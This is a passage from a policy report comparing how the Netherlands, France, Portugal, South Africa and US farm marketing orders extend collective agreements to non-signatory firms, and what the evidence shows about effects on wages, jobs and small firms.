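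Extension has not stopped coverage from gradually declining, from 76.7 per cent in 2010. The number of workers with an agreement has not fallen, but employment has apparently grown in industries that have none. In IT services, which employ 232,800 people, coverage was only 3.2 per cent in 2024. Extension can do little in such an industry, because it requires an existing agreement and a well-organised group of employers. More recently coverage has been steady. *De arbeidsmarkt in cijfers 2025*, from the national statistics office CBS, puts the share of employee jobs with an agreement at 72.3 per cent in 2024 and 72.7 per cent in 2025.

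A lower threshold would probably raise coverage. The Stichting van de Arbeid (2026), the joint body of the national employers' and union federations, acknowledged this in advice first given in July 2025, but opposed lowering it because agreements could then be extended with less support within an industry. In May 2026 the minister still cited 55 per cent as the minimum.

### Low union membership

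The share of employees who belong to a union fell from 18.4 per cent in 2018 to 15.3 per cent in 2025. In hospitality it was 7.5 per cent, although the industry's three extended agreements covered 413,200 workers. Critics say the system requires little consent from workers, because a union with few members can sign an agreement and the minister can then impose it on firms where the union may have no members.

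The framework sets no test of union membership in any of its bands. Between 55 and 60 per cent, a negotiating union's refusal to sign may be evidence of weak support, but the framework does not require a count of the workers that union represents. The Staatscourant's *Groenten en Fruit, groothandel in, 2026* (2026) records that in January 2026 the minister extended an agreement for the fruit and vegetable wholesale trade that one employers' association had signed with two unions, CNV and RMU. FNV, the country's largest union federation, was not a party, but its signature would not have changed the share.

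The share therefore falls if employers leave their association, and the minister may then have to refuse an extension, but it does not change if workers leave their union. In a letter of October 2025, the minister nevertheless warned that a continuing decline in membership on either side could call the legitimacy of the organisations into question and eventually undermine support for the system.

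The Stichting van de Arbeid replies that support for an agreement is not the same as union membership. It cites a 2023 survey in which more than 90 per cent of employees considered their collective agreement important, and the minister adds that at least three quarters are satisfied with theirs each year. Membership is an imperfect measure of support because workers also join unions for other reasons. In Scandinavia, membership is high partly because unions help to run unemployment insurance.

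This is a reasonable defence of collective agreements in general but a weaker one of a particular extension, because a worker who values having an agreement may still dislike the one a union has just signed. The survey figures come from employees, so they cannot show whether the firms that stayed out would accept the terms.

One union, Alternatief voor Vakbond, lets every employee vote on a draft agreement, including non-members. The Stichting van de Arbeid wants unions to consult non-members more widely but distinguishes between polling them and giving them a vote, because a union has obligations to its members under its own rules. Wider consultation would tell negotiators more about what workers want, but non-members still could not reject an agreement.

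With no membership test, much depends on whether the union is independent of the employer. The framework requires independence, in line with an ILO convention, but the 1927 act on collective agreements does not. In April 2025 a court in Rotterdam held that an interested party could not rely directly on the convention to challenge a union's independence, and that the 1927 act contained no independence standard. The government now intends to add one. Text proposed by the Stichting van de Arbeid would require each side to be free of interference from the other, and a union to have at least one member within the agreement's scope.

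## France: near-universal extension on the consent of organised employers

Only 11.2 per cent of French employees belonged to a union in 2013, an even smaller share than in the Netherlands, yet collective agreements cover nearly all employees. One reason is that the labour minister extends industry agreements almost automatically, according to *Les extensions administratives des accords de branche en France* (2017), a note from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). French law sets thresholds of 8, 30 and 50 per cent, but it applies them to workers who voted and employers that joined an association, so an agreement can meet them all with the support of only a small part of its industry.

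### Who may sign and who may block

In this context, the French call an industry a branch. For a long time, a branch was whatever its collective agreement covered, and unions and employers' associations drew the boundaries themselves, according to *Commentaire Décision n° 2019-816 QPC du 29 novembre 2019* (2019), a commentary from the Conseil constitutionnel, France's constitutional court.

Within a branch, only some organisations count as representative. The legal scholar Nicole Maggi-Germain writes that this status originally existed to let organisations sign agreements that could be extended. The French tests mostly measure how representative the negotiating organisations are, whereas the Dutch test measures how much of an industry supports a particular agreement.

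To be representative in a branch, a union must win at least 8 per cent of the vote in workplace elections and meet some other criteria (Poutvaara, Nikolka and colleagues, *Comparative study about the powers and the representativeness of employee representatives*, 2017). Only representative unions can sign an agreement.

The signing unions must also have won at least 30 per cent of the votes cast for representative unions, "regardless of the number of voters", according to *Article L2232-6 of the French Labour Code*, French Business Law's translation of the statute. Votes for unions without representative status are not counted. Unions that did not sign then have 15 days to object. The agreement fails if the objectors won a majority of the votes for representative unions, so a union that dislikes the agreement but stays silent helps it to survive. Until the end of the election cycle, only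 organisations that signed or later joined the agreement can open talks on revising it, according to *Les nouvelles règles de la négociation collective* (2023), a guide from the CGT, one of the five national union confederations.

An employers' association need not be representative to sign an agreement, because at that stage its signature binds only its own members. But the agreement can be extended only if the branch's joint committee of representative organisations negotiated it. The state has measured the membership of employers' associations since a 2014 reform. The number of member firms is now one criterion of representativeness, along with others such as independence, financial transparency and at least two years' existence, according to Cahuc, Combe and colleagues (2022), in *Rapport d'activité 2018-2022*.

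Employers' main power over an extension comes after the agreement is signed. Once the government publishes notice of a planned extension, representative employers' associations have one month to oppose it in writing, with reasons. Under *Article L2261-19 of the French Labour Code* (French Business Law), the extension does not need a majority in favour, but the opposing associations block it if their members employ more than half of the employees of all firms that belong to representative associations in the branch.

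At the national level, where some agreements cover several industries, the largest employers' confederation, MEDEF, can block an extension alone. The ministerial order *Arrêté du 9 février 2024*, posted by the state labour office in Normandy (DREETS Normandie, 2024), gives it a weight of 69.21 per cent. The other two representative confederations, one for small and medium-sized firms and one for local businesses, cannot block an extension even together.

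### How a minority of firms can bind a branch

Counts after the 2014 reform showed that about one firm in four belongs to an employers' association and that these firms employ two thirds of workers. The invented branch below has the same proportions.

| Group | Firms | Employees | Weight in the 50% test |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Association A, which signs | 100 | 12,000 | 60% |
| Association B, which objects | 150 | 8,000 | 40% |
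| Firms in no association | 750 | 10,000 | None |
| Whole branch | 1,000 | 30,000 | |

Association B has more member firms than A but cannot stop the extension, because the law weighs associations by how many people their members employ. It gives no weight to the 750 unorganised firms, even if all of them object. The minister may therefore extend the agreement to 900 firms that did not sign it, because an association with 10 per cent of the firms and 40 per cent of the workers did. In the Netherlands the same agreement would fall well short of the 55 per cent threshold, and it would also have failed the old German test.

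The required support among workers can be smaller still. Suppose 9,000 of the 30,000 workers vote for representative unions, and three unions receive 3,150, 3,600 and 2,250 of these votes. The first union can sign alone because it has 35 per cent of these votes, although only 10.5 per cent of the branch's workers voted for it. The other two can defeat the agreement only if both object, because neither has a majority by itself.

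If unorganised firms with slightly more than 4,000 employees in total joined Association B, it would outweigh Association A and could block extensions after the next official count. The rule gives firms a reason to organise, but it ignores the views of those that have not. In *Représentativité des organisations professionnelles*, a written question to the labour minister, National Assembly member Christophe Naegelen complained that a minority of firms could impose an agreement on the majority. He was objecting to the law as written, and the figures in this example support his complaint.

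Some branches are much less organised than the average. Cahuc and colleagues put the share of clothing retail firms that belong to an association at 3.27 per cent. An agreement in that branch can still be extended on the same terms as one in a well-organised industry, because the 50 per cent test does not require a minimum number of members.

Since 2015, however, a membership rate below 5 per cent has been enough for the minister to start merging a branch into a similar one. A 2016 law removed the right of the organisations concerned to veto such mergers. Mergers have helped to cut the number of branches from nearly 700 to about 230. Each merger changes the group of firms and workers in which support is measured. In 2019, after a challenge by two performing-arts unions, the Conseil constitutionnel struck down a provision that had let the minister merge branches solely to make their boundaries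 more coherent. It upheld several other grounds for a merger, including a small number of employees.

### The minister's review

A single representative union or employers' association can request an extension, and the minister can also start the procedure without a request, according to French Business Law's *Article L2261-24*. Anyone with an interest, including a firm that did not sign, has 15 days after the notice is published to comment. A national commission of unions, employers and state officials then gives an opinion.

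If two employers' organisations or two unions on that commission object in writing, the minister must consult it again, this time on the consequences of the extension. The minister may still go ahead but must give reasons (French Business Law, *Article L2261-27*). Employers from other industries can therefore delay an extension but, unlike their German counterparts, cannot veto it.

Most of the review concerns legality. Under the Labour Code, as reproduced by the political website Initiative communiste (2017), the minister can exclude clauses that contradict the law. The minister can also exclude a clause that does not suit the branch, if the rest of the agreement works without it. If a clause is incomplete, the minister can extend it with a reservation that the legal rules also apply.

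These corrections are common, but refusals are rare. In 2024 the commission's subcommittees examined 849 texts, according to the Ministère du Travail's *La négociation collective en 2024* (2025). The main subcommittee recorded reservations on 313 texts, exclusions from 67 and six refusals. The subcommittee for health and welfare insurance recorded another three refusals, bringing the total to about 1 per cent of the texts. But in 2021 the main subcommittee had recorded 74 refusals. Some grounds for refusal are technical, such as signing a text under the registration number of a branch that no longer exists.

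The ministry extended 818 texts in 2024, according to provisional figures, and between 577 and 1,089 a year over the preceding decade. These totals include amendments such as new pay scales, so they are not directly comparable with the 225 extended agreements in force in Germany. In 2024, extending a wage agreement took 48 days on average, and extending other texts took 144. Labour ministry officials quoted by the Conseil constitutionnel say extension has helped bring collective agreements to about 95 per cent of employees.

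The minister can also apply an extended agreement to a different industry or area where bargaining is lacking and conditions are similar, a step called enlargement (*élargissement*). In 2024 the ministry applied three texts from retail fishmongers to the wholesale fish trade. Enlargement is rare, with only four texts that year, but it requires no consent from employers in the industry that receives the rules.

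### Competition and the expert group

The minister may also refuse an extension in the general interest. The OECD found in July 2017 that ministers almost never used this power, and that they based refusals on legal defects, never on economic or social arguments. That September the government amended the Labour Code to make the ground more specific. The ordinance, reproduced by CGT, lets the minister refuse an extension for reasons of general interest, "notably" excessive harm to free competition.

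The same ordinance created a group of experts to assess the economic and social effects of proposed extensions. The first five members, economists and lawyers who worked unpaid, took office in March 2018. The minister can refer an agreement to them on her own initiative and must do so if a representative union or employers' association makes a reasoned request, according to French Business Law's *Article L2261-27-1*. A firm that belongs to no association cannot make such a request. The group has two months to report, and if it misses that deadline, the law presumes it has no objection. Its opinion does not bind the minister.

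In its first four years the group gave seven opinions, five of them at the request of employers' associations. The most critical opinion concerned security firms that transport cash. When a customer changed contractor, the agreement required the new firm to take over some of the old firm's staff, under a formula based partly on the old firm's turnover per employee. The experts accepted the principle of transferring staff, which protected workers against dismissal. But they concluded that the formula could deter new firms from entering the market, and that in the long run this harm to competition was disproportionate to the social benefit. They expected little effect in the short run because almost every firm already applied the agreement.

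The experts were less concerned about other cases. A minority association in the plastics industry challenged a pay agreement of May 2020, but the experts found that actual wages already exceeded the new minimums in firms of every size. They put the cost of paid leave for plastics workers with sick children at 0.08 per cent of the industry's wage bill. In an earlier review of 39 agreements, they had found that most changed existing terms only marginally.

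The experts had more trouble finding out what unorganised firms thought. A planned email survey in three branches needed 60,000 addresses to obtain 1,000 replies, but the polling company could find only 9,000. The experts settled for a telephone survey of clothing retailers, which cost just over €20,000. Association members made up 53 per cent of the firms surveyed but about 3 per cent of the branch. Some respondents did not know the agreements, and the group gave up on such surveys.

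In 2024 the experts gave four opinions without reservations, and all four agreements were extended. In one case they acknowledged that new rules for drivers who transport people with reduced mobility would be expensive. But the most expensive rule already appeared in an earlier extended agreement, and applying the others only to association members would have given non-members an unfair advantage. Protecting competition can therefore be a reason to extend an agreement as well as to refuse. The experts' reasoning assumes that the agreed terms are reasonable, since costs that are equal for every firm can still be too high for some.

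### Provisions for firms with fewer than 50 employees

Small firms are less likely to belong to an association and so have less influence on what it signs. Under another ordinance of September 2017, a branch agreement can be extended only if it contains specific terms for firms with fewer than 50 employees or justifies the absence of such terms, according to the draft published by DREETS Normandie (2017). This requirement became Article L2261-23-1 of the Labour Code (Journal officiel, *Ordonnance n° 2017-1385 du 22 septembre 2017*, 2017).

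This requires negotiators to consider small firms but not to offer them easier terms. They may instead explain why no special terms are needed, so an agreement that treats a shop with five employees like a chain with 5,000 can still qualify for extension. The OECD had suggested going further, for instance by letting young, growing firms stay outside an extension or comply later. It pointed to Dutch metalworking, which has one extended agreement for firms with at least 35 employees and another for smaller ones.

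The September ordinance also gave a firm's own collective agreement precedence over the branch agreement, except on listed subjects. These include minimum wages, job classifications and training funds, so a holdout cannot use its own agreement to pay less than the branch minimum. The OECD had warned that small firms often lack the staff or employee representatives to negotiate their own agreements. In an extreme case, it added, large firms could agree to generous terms for the whole branch and then negotiate exemptions for themselves, leaving smaller competitors to bear the cost.

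### The OECD's criticism and the case for extension

The OECD mainly objects that France extends agreements often and under weak conditions. France sets no minimum share of the workforce that the signing employers must employ, and a firm cannot apply for a dispensation, as it can in the Netherlands, although it can challenge the extension in court. If the signatories are a few large, productive firms, the agreed wages may be more than small or young firms can afford, and incumbents can use extension to keep out competitors. The concern is about possible misuse, and the OECD knew of no study of the effects of extension in France itself. It relied on research from other countries, and some of those studies found job losses.

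It recommended assessing the economic effects before each extension, setting a higher bar for employers' representativeness and allowing exemptions. Two months later, France set up an expert group that resembles the first proposal, but the group sees only a handful of the hundreds of texts extended each year. France did not adopt a minimum share for employers.

The OECD itself saw difficulties with such a threshold. It could not say what the minimum should be because branch-by-branch data were not available, and even national estimates of the share of private-sector employees in affiliated firms differed, at 75 per cent in one source and 56 per cent in another. It also noted that Portugal introduced a 50 per cent test in 2012 and later dropped it, after firms lost interest in signing agreements that would not apply to their competitors.

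French unions defend extension as a matter of equal rights. The CGT opposed the expert group, arguing that it was a further obstacle to extending agreements and undermined the rights of workers in the same branch to common guarantees. CFE-CGC, the confederation of managerial staff, feared delays and wanted the group to work openly with the commission that reviews extensions. At the end of the group's first term, some unions and employers still disputed the need for it, but Cahuc and colleagues report that nobody had contested the substance of its opinions.

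For employers, the main argument for extension is that it prevents underbidding, and the Labour Code makes regulating competition between firms one of a branch's tasks. But most requests to the expert group came from associations that had doubts about an extension, which shows that employers are not united on this. The OECD also accepts some of the case for extension, namely that it can secure equal treatment, keep bargaining stable and sustain shared training schemes. Bargaining coverage held up in France while it fell in many other countries.

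France's high statutory minimum wage also limits what extension can add at the bottom of the pay scale. In both the plastics and the law-firm agreements that the experts examined, part of the increase only brought the lowest grades up to the legal minimum. Near-automatic extension therefore adds less to the wage costs of firms that did not sign than the coverage figures suggest. The minimum wage does less to limit the effect of rules such as the cash-transport formula, which affected who could enter the market.

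## What extension does to wages, jobs and small firms

An extended wage floor sets the same minimum hourly rate for every firm in an industry, but a rise that adds little to a highly mechanised firm's costs can put a competitor that relies on manual work out of business. The firms that negotiate an agreement may therefore gain from a higher wage, provided the government makes their rivals pay it too, a strategy economists call raising rivals' costs.

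### How a higher wage can help the firm that pays it

Suppose two firms make the same chair. Firm A uses one hour of labour and €30 of machinery and materials per chair. Firm B uses three hours and €6.

| Cost of one chair | Firm A | Firm B |
|---|---:|---:|
| Both pay €12 an hour | €42 | €42 |
| Only A pays €15 | €45 | €42 |
| Both pay €15 | €45 | €51 |

If only A signs an agreement at €15 an hour, B can undercut it by €3 a chair. Once the government extends the agreement to B, B's chair costs €51 to make, €6 more than A's. A can then charge almost €51 without losing customers to B, so it may earn more than before even though it pays its workers €3 an hour more. If B closes and A takes over its orders, each of those chairs takes one hour of work instead of three, so most of the work B provided disappears.

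Hijzen and Martins (2020), in *No Extension without Representation?*, cite two formal versions of this argument. In 2001 Haucap, Pauly and Wey showed that employers' associations can use extension to raise the labour costs of firms that might enter their market. In a 1996 model by Moll, only the largest and most productive firms bargain. Extension protects them from less productive competitors and even lets them pay lower wages.

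The effect depends on what B already pays. If its workers earn €16, a floor of €15 changes nothing. A gets the same advantage whether it wants to ruin B or only to avoid being undercut, so we cannot infer its motive from the arithmetic. Job losses in small firms would therefore be evidence that extension harms them, but not that larger firms planned the harm.

Some evidence about motive comes from Germany, where Günther and Höpner write that industries such as construction used extension to stop outside firms from undercutting existing wages and conditions to enter the market. They do not estimate how many jobs this eliminated or saved. The most detailed estimates come from Portugal.

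### Portugal's 30,000 minimum wages

Until 2011 the Portuguese government extended almost every industry agreement. Without extension, an agreement bound only union members who worked for members of the employers' association. In 2009 about 11 per cent of workers belonged to unions and about 25 per cent of firms belonged to employers' associations. Portuguese labour law already regulated most other working conditions in detail, so the agreements mainly added a minimum wage for each type of job. There were about 30,000 of these minimums (Martins 2014, *30,000 minimum wages*).

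When the government extended the 2010 construction agreement, most of the firms paying below its wage floors had nine or fewer employees. The agreement covered 20,000 employers and 300,000 workers, with floors from €380 a month for apprentices to €841 for managers. The employment ministry estimated that the extension would affect 60,000 workers, 25,000 of whom earned at least 6 per cent less than the new minimum for their job. The government issued the extension in July but backdated it to January, so firms paying below the floors also owed arrears, which they could pay in up to four monthly instalments from September.

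Martins combined the dates of such extensions with monthly social security records for every firm in the country from 2007 to 2011. The government issued 375 extensions between 2008 and 2011, and he left out 71 that applied only to certain regions. The extensions came out at different times of the year, so he could compare an industry in the four months after an extension with industries that had not just had one. He controlled for lasting differences between about 1,400 narrowly defined industries and for monthly trends in broader sectors.

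Employment fell by 2.0 per cent in those four months, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 1.2 to 2.8 per cent. The fall was 2.6 per cent among firms with an average of nine or fewer employees. Hiring dropped by 4.1 per cent, while the number of workers leaving their jobs did not change significantly. Firms also used 1.4 per cent more independent contractors, to whom the wage floors did not apply. The average industry had 2,096 employees and 214 contractors, so it gained about three contractors and lost about 42 employees.

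Employment might have fallen because of the agreement itself or whatever led the parties to sign it, rather than because of its extension. To test this, Martins used 15 extensions that the government had announced in 2011 but did not issue at the usual time. Employment in those industries did not change significantly, which suggests that the legal obligation on firms that had not signed caused the losses. When he compared only industries that had an extension at some point, the estimated loss shrank to 1.3 per cent.

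The hiring estimates are harder to reconcile with a loss of this size. The average industry hired about 60 people a month, so a 4.1 per cent drop means two or three fewer hires a month, or about ten over the whole period, well short of 42. This is only a rough check because industries differ widely, but it is a reason to be less confident in the 2 per cent figure than its confidence interval suggests.

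### The suspension of June 2011

A change of government in Portugal in 2011 provided a second way to measure the effect. Portugal asked for a bailout in April, during the sovereign debt crisis. A new government took office on 21 June and immediately suspended extensions. Extensions usually took months to process, so the suspension affected agreements that employers and unions had concluded well before anyone could have expected it. Every agreement published before 24 January had been extended, but none published between 1 March and 20 June received an extension within a year.

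Hijzen and Martins used regression discontinuity to compare industries on either side of a 1 March cutoff. Their main sample contained 31 agreements, 18 of them from after the cutoff. Between October 2010 and October 2011, employment grew about 5 to 10 percentage points less where the government had extended the agreement.

These estimates are imprecise. In one of the main versions, the estimated loss is 5.8 points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 1 to 11. The effect on growth is no longer statistically significant if the calculation allows for curved rather than straight time trends.

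The two groups also differed beforehand. Industries with extended agreements had much smaller firms and exported far less, and their employment had grown almost 9 points faster in the previous year. Hijzen and Martins controlled for firm size and exports. To account for the earlier growth, they preferred to measure the change in each industry's growth rate from the year before, which gave larger losses of 10 to 16 points. But if part of the earlier growth was temporary, this method would count the slowdown that followed as an effect of extension.

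Martins also had a stake in the study's findings. As the paper discloses, he was Portugal's secretary of state for employment from 2011 to 2013 and shared responsibility for the policy that the study evaluates.

The evidence that firms outside the employers' association bore most of the losses is weaker than the evidence that employment fell. If extension mainly harms firms that had no part in the negotiations, non-members should lose more than members. One version of the preferred calculation found this, with losses of 12 points for non-members and 5 for members. Another version found a loss for non-members and a gain for members, which fits the theory of raising rivals' costs even better. But a third version, which did not adjust for earlier growth, found a significant loss only among members.

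Some of the damage may have come from backdating. The typical extension in this period took about 180 days to issue, and firms outside the association then owed up to six months of back pay, in a recession and with little access to credit. Hijzen and Martins estimated the effect of an extension issued without delay. One calculation still showed a substantial loss among non-members, though about 40 per cent smaller, and another showed no effect on employment. Both calculations assume that each day of delay does the same harm. A country that does not backdate its extensions, such as the Netherlands, should probably expect smaller losses than Portugal had in 2011.

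### Two sides of a district border

In South Africa, bargaining councils of employers and unions negotiate agreements for an industry, and the government can extend these agreements to firms outside the council. An agreement may apply in one district but not in the next. In *High Unemployment Yet Few Small Firms*, Magruder (2012) compared the same industries across the borders between such districts. Councils tend to form in places with particular kinds of labour market, so comparing distant regions would be misleading. Neighbouring districts are more alike, so a sudden difference at the border is easier to attribute to the agreement.

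*High unemployment yet few small firms* found that the agreements reduced employment in an industry by 8 to 13 per cent, mostly in small firms. If firms had moved across the border to avoid an agreement, comparing the two sides would have exaggerated the loss, because each job that moved would reduce employment on one side and raise it on the other. The policy-paper version reports that relocation does not explain the result.

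Martins's 2 per cent is not directly comparable with the gap at a South African border. He measured the first four months after an extension, usually one that updated an existing agreement, while the South African gap can include jobs that firms did not create over years. Both studies found larger losses in small firms, despite using different methods in very different labour markets. The harm to small firms is therefore one of the better supported findings about extension, although its size elsewhere is uncertain.

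### New firms

The theory of Haucap and colleagues is about firms that have not yet entered the market, and there is little evidence on these. Martins counted a firm as new in the month it first appeared in social security records, and found no significant change in the number of new firms after an extension. But the average industry gained only about two new firms a month, with wide variation, so a moderate effect would be hard to detect. Four months is also a short time to observe decisions to start a business. Almost everybody expected the government to extend the next agreement too, so someone deterred by high wage floors may have given up the idea long before the extension.

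He did find that 4 per cent more firms closed, or about one additional closure every ten months in an average industry. The number of employees in closing firms did not rise significantly, which suggests that the additional closures involved very small firms. The abstract of the 2021 published version, *30,000 Minimum Wages*, attributes the fall in employment to reduced hiring and does not mention closures.

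Hijzen and Martins could not study new firms because they had data on firms' association membership only for 2010, so they followed firms that already existed that year. Magruder's border comparison is the most relevant evidence, because missing small firms would contribute to the gap in employment. But the gap alone cannot show whether firms never opened, closed or stayed small. The main competition objection to extension is that it keeps competitors out of a market, but how far it does so remains largely a theoretical question.

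### Gains for the lowest paid

Hijzen and Martins also compared wage growth among workers who had a job in both 2010 and 2011. At the fifth percentile of pay in each job category, wages grew 5 to 8 percentage points faster where the government had extended the agreement. They found no significant effect at the 20th percentile. The gap between the lowest paid and the median narrowed by about as much as low wages rose, but this estimate was statistically weak. They concluded that extension involves a trade-off between employment and the pay of low-wage workers.

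The workers who gained are those who stayed employed. The comparison leaves out anyone who lost a job and cannot include people whom firms would otherwise have hired. In Martins's study, firms' total wage bill fell by 2.2 per cent after an extension, so the pay lost through job losses and reduced hiring exceeded the pay rises, at least during the first four months.

A firm can meet a higher wage floor without cutting jobs if it redirects planned raises to its lowest-paid workers. Suppose a firm has one worker on €14 an hour and another on €18, and plans to give the second a rise of €1. If an extension raises the floor to €15, the firm can give that euro to the first worker instead. Its wage bill is the same as planned, and the gap between the two workers is smaller. Martins found that average wages did not change significantly after an extension even though the floors had risen, which suggests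 that firms adjusted in this way. A firm whose workers all earn the minimum does not have this option. The more an industry pays above its floors, as the French plastics industry did, the less an extension should cost.

Dutch results are more favourable to extension. According to Hijzen and Martins, a 2002 study by Hartog, Leuven and Teulings found that extension made little difference in the Netherlands, and a 2016 study by De Ridder and Euwals found suggestive evidence that it raises wages but did not examine jobs. Across countries, Murtin, de Serres and Hijzen found in 2014 that unemployment was not systematically higher where collective agreements covered many more workers than belonged to unions, though the results looked worse in countries with high taxes on labour. Cross-country comparisons can miss job losses in a single industry, particularly if those workers find jobs elsewhere.

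The requirement that signatory employers employ a majority of the workers may explain the Dutch results, since an association with so many members may agree on terms that more firms can afford. But Dutch agreements also differ in content. *Frontal assault versus incremental change* (Hijzen, Martins and Parlevliet, 2019) cites a 2014 survey in which 28 per cent of Dutch agreements let firms depart from the terms in either direction. Portuguese agreements traditionally did not let firms offer workers worse terms. The Netherlands also lets firms apply for exemptions and does not backdate extensions. Any of these differences could account for smaller job losses, even without a threshold.

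The state of the economy matters too. Portugal was in recession in 2008, 2009 and 2011, when firms had most reason to hold wages down. Hijzen and Martins warn that their large estimates may not apply in periods of growth. Martins's estimates ranged from 1.3 to 2.9 per cent across different parts of his study period, but the whole period was short and the economy was weak for most of it.

### Portugal's 50 per cent rule

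Portugal is also the clearest case of a country that introduced a threshold and then abandoned it. Before 2011 the ministry prepared a short study of how many workers an extension would affect and how much their wages would rise, but approval was hardly ever in doubt. Hijzen and colleagues believe that, if the study had any influence, large wage increases made an extension more likely. Firms could object but rarely did. Some may have expected to lose or worried about their reputation with banks and business partners. Others may have ignored the agreement because inspections were uncommon.

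In return for the bailout, the EU, the European Central Bank and the International Monetary Fund required Portugal to define clear criteria for extension. The criteria had to include how representative the negotiating parties were and how extension would affect the competitive position of outside firms. The 2012 reform ended backdating and let the government extend an agreement only if members of the employers' association employed at least half of the industry's workers.

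Few associations could meet the new standard. Hijzen and colleagues estimate that member firms employed about 40 per cent of private-sector workers in 2010, and the share was well below half in most industries with a recent agreement. The number of extensions had already collapsed during the suspension and stayed low afterwards, as Martins's figures show.

| Year | Industry agreements | Extensions | Workers under that year's industry agreements |
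|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 2008 | 172 | 178 | 1.78 million |
| 2009 | 142 | 128 | 1.30 million |
| 2010 | 141 | 140 | 1.31 million |
| 2011 | 93 | 24 | 1.16 million |
| 2012 | 36 | 13 | 0.29 million |

(Extensions can outnumber agreements because some applied to agreements from the year before.)

Employers and unions signed far fewer agreements as well. This fits the OECD's explanation that employers lost interest in agreements that would not bind their competitors, but the recession also left less to negotiate about.

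The last column counts only workers whose agreement the parties had signed or renewed that year. Its sharp fall means that far fewer workers had recently updated minimum wages, not that three quarters of covered workers lost their protection. In Portugal an expired agreement can continue to apply, even to firms outside the association, and in 2019 Hijzen and colleagues still put the share of employees covered by industry agreements at around three quarters. An old wage floor still binds a firm, but it costs the firm less each year as inflation reduces its value.

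In July 2014, after the bailout programme had ended, the government added an alternative to the 50 per cent test, effective January 2015. An association could now also qualify if at least 30 per cent of its members were small or medium-sized firms, defined as those with fewer than 250 employees, regardless of how much of the industry it represented. For example, an association of 100 firms that employed 10 per cent of the workers could qualify if 30 of its members had fewer than 250 employees. Almost every association met this condition, so the threshold was no longer much of an obstacle.

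The alternative test did little to give the smallest firms a say, although it sounded like a protection for small firms. A company with 240 employees counted as small or medium-sized, whereas the firms most affected by the construction agreement had nine or fewer. The test also did not measure whether small members had any influence within their association.

The number of extensions recovered modestly in 2015. In June 2017 the government abolished the representativeness criteria, and by 2020 extension was again almost automatic. The 50 per cent rule had been in force as the only way to qualify for extension for little more than two years.

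### Whether the threshold itself makes a difference

None of these studies isolates the effect of a threshold. Portugal introduced its 50 per cent rule at the same time as it ended backdating, and between 2012 and 2014 it also froze the national minimum wage and made dismissals easier. Hijzen and Martins argue that the rule indirectly helped employment by reducing the number of extensions, but they inferred this from the harm they had measured before the rule existed. A rule that blocks most extensions will prevent whatever harm they do, along with their benefits. It is a separate question whether the agreements that pass a threshold are less harmful than those that fail.

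Hijzen and Martins used their 31 agreements to test whether job losses were smaller where association members employed a larger share of the industry's workers, and found no consistent effect. They got similar results when they split the agreements at a share of 30 per cent and at 50 per cent. But very few industries were above 50 per cent, so the test would probably have missed any benefit from majority support. They also suggest that a bare majority may not be enough, or that market leaders may dominate the negotiations even in an association with many small members. Such dominance would be a problem for any threshold based on the number of employees.

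A better test would compare many agreements just below a threshold with many just above it. The Dutch limits of 55 and 60 per cent are hard to use this way because the parties supply their own figures and draw the boundaries of their industry. An association at 54 per cent has good reason to recruit a few more firms or leave out a poorly organised trade before it applies. Agreements just above the limit may therefore come from more determined or better-run associations, which could explain a difference in employment.

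Thresholds can also change how the parties behave in ways that employment data do not capture. Hijzen and Martins think that introducing a threshold gradually could encourage employers' associations to recruit, which might improve the agreements over time. *The State of Collective Bargaining in South Africa* (2007) reports that the building industry council in the Cape improved its finances and registered many more firms and workers under a new chief executive. But the employers' associations and unions on the council recruited few of them, so their members made up a shrinking share of the registered industry, and the labour department refused to extend the council's agreement. The council would have been more likely to keep its extension if it had left those firms unregistered.

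## US farm marketing orders: producers vote and handlers are bound

The labour laws of Germany, the Netherlands and France bind employers to terms that other employers have accepted. Under US farm law, by contrast, growers or dairy farmers vote on marketing orders, which are federal regulations of the sale of their product in a region. The orders bind handlers, the firms that pack, process or first sell the product, and can take effect even if every handler opposes them.

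The main provisions of the Agricultural Marketing Agreement Act of 1937 on these orders are in *7 USC 608c*. A milk order requires handlers to pay farmers at least a minimum price, which depends on how the milk is used. Orders for fruit, vegetables and nuts may set grades and sizes, require inspection, fund research and advertising, or limit how much of a crop handlers may sell.

No order applies to a producer "in his capacity as a producer", although a grower who also packs fruit for sale is a handler in that part of the business. *California Federal Milk Marketing Order Final Decision* (2018), a US Department of Agriculture handout, says that federal orders do not regulate dairy farmers but benefit them because they sell to regulated handlers. This is a fair description of an order that sets a minimum price, but it is less complete for one that limits sales, since growers cannot sell fruit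 that no handler may take.

### From proposal to final decision

The Secretary of Agriculture must give notice of a hearing whenever there is reason to believe an order would advance the Act's policy. After the hearing, interested parties may submit briefs, and USDA publishes a recommended decision for public comment. The Secretary then decides whether to issue a final decision and put it to a vote, according to the University of Wisconsin–Madison Extension's *The Referendum Process for Federal Milk Marketing Orders (FMMOs)*.

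The Secretary can issue an order only after finding, based on the hearing evidence, that the order and all its terms would tend to advance the Act's policy. This resembles the German public interest test, but the Secretary must state the finding in the order itself.

The process is slow. When USDA changed the price formulas in all 11 federal milk orders, the hearing took 49 days between August 2023 and January 2024 and covered 21 proposals from the dairy industry (USDA 2025). USDA issued a recommended decision in July 2024, received 128 comments, and issued its final decision in November. Farmers then voted, and most of the changes took effect on 1 June 2025, more than 21 months after the hearing opened.

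### When handlers refuse to sign

Normally an order can take effect only if handlers of at least 50 per cent of the volume have signed a marketing agreement with the same rules. For California citrus the threshold is 80 per cent. Farmers' co-operatives count towards the threshold only if they process, distribute or ship the product. Growers must also approve the order. An order that meets both conditions extends an agreement in the ordinary sense, because handlers of much of the product have already accepted its terms.

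If too few handlers sign, the Secretary can still issue the order after making two further findings: that the refusal tends to prevent the Act's policy from taking effect, and that the order is the only practical means of advancing the growers' interests under that policy. The growers must still approve the order by the same margins.

German employers can stop an extension with three votes on a committee, whereas by refusing to sign, most American handlers can only make the Secretary justify the order more fully. If they don't sign, the government has no agreement to extend, but the order must still regulate in the same way as a proposed marketing agreement on which the Secretary has held a hearing. Handlers can therefore at least contest the terms in advance.

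Processors of a few crops do have a veto. An order for cherries, apples, cranberries or grapefruit for canning or freezing needs the approval of processors that account for more than half of the volume canned or frozen.

Once an order is in force, a handler can petition the Secretary to change it or grant an exemption, but must argue that the order, or a duty under it, is unlawful. Showing that its business differs from others in the industry, as a firm would for a Dutch dispensation, would not be enough. The handler has 20 days to challenge an unfavourable ruling in a federal district court. If it petitioned in good faith, it owes no penalties for violations between the filing and the ruling.

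### Who may vote, and how much a vote weighs

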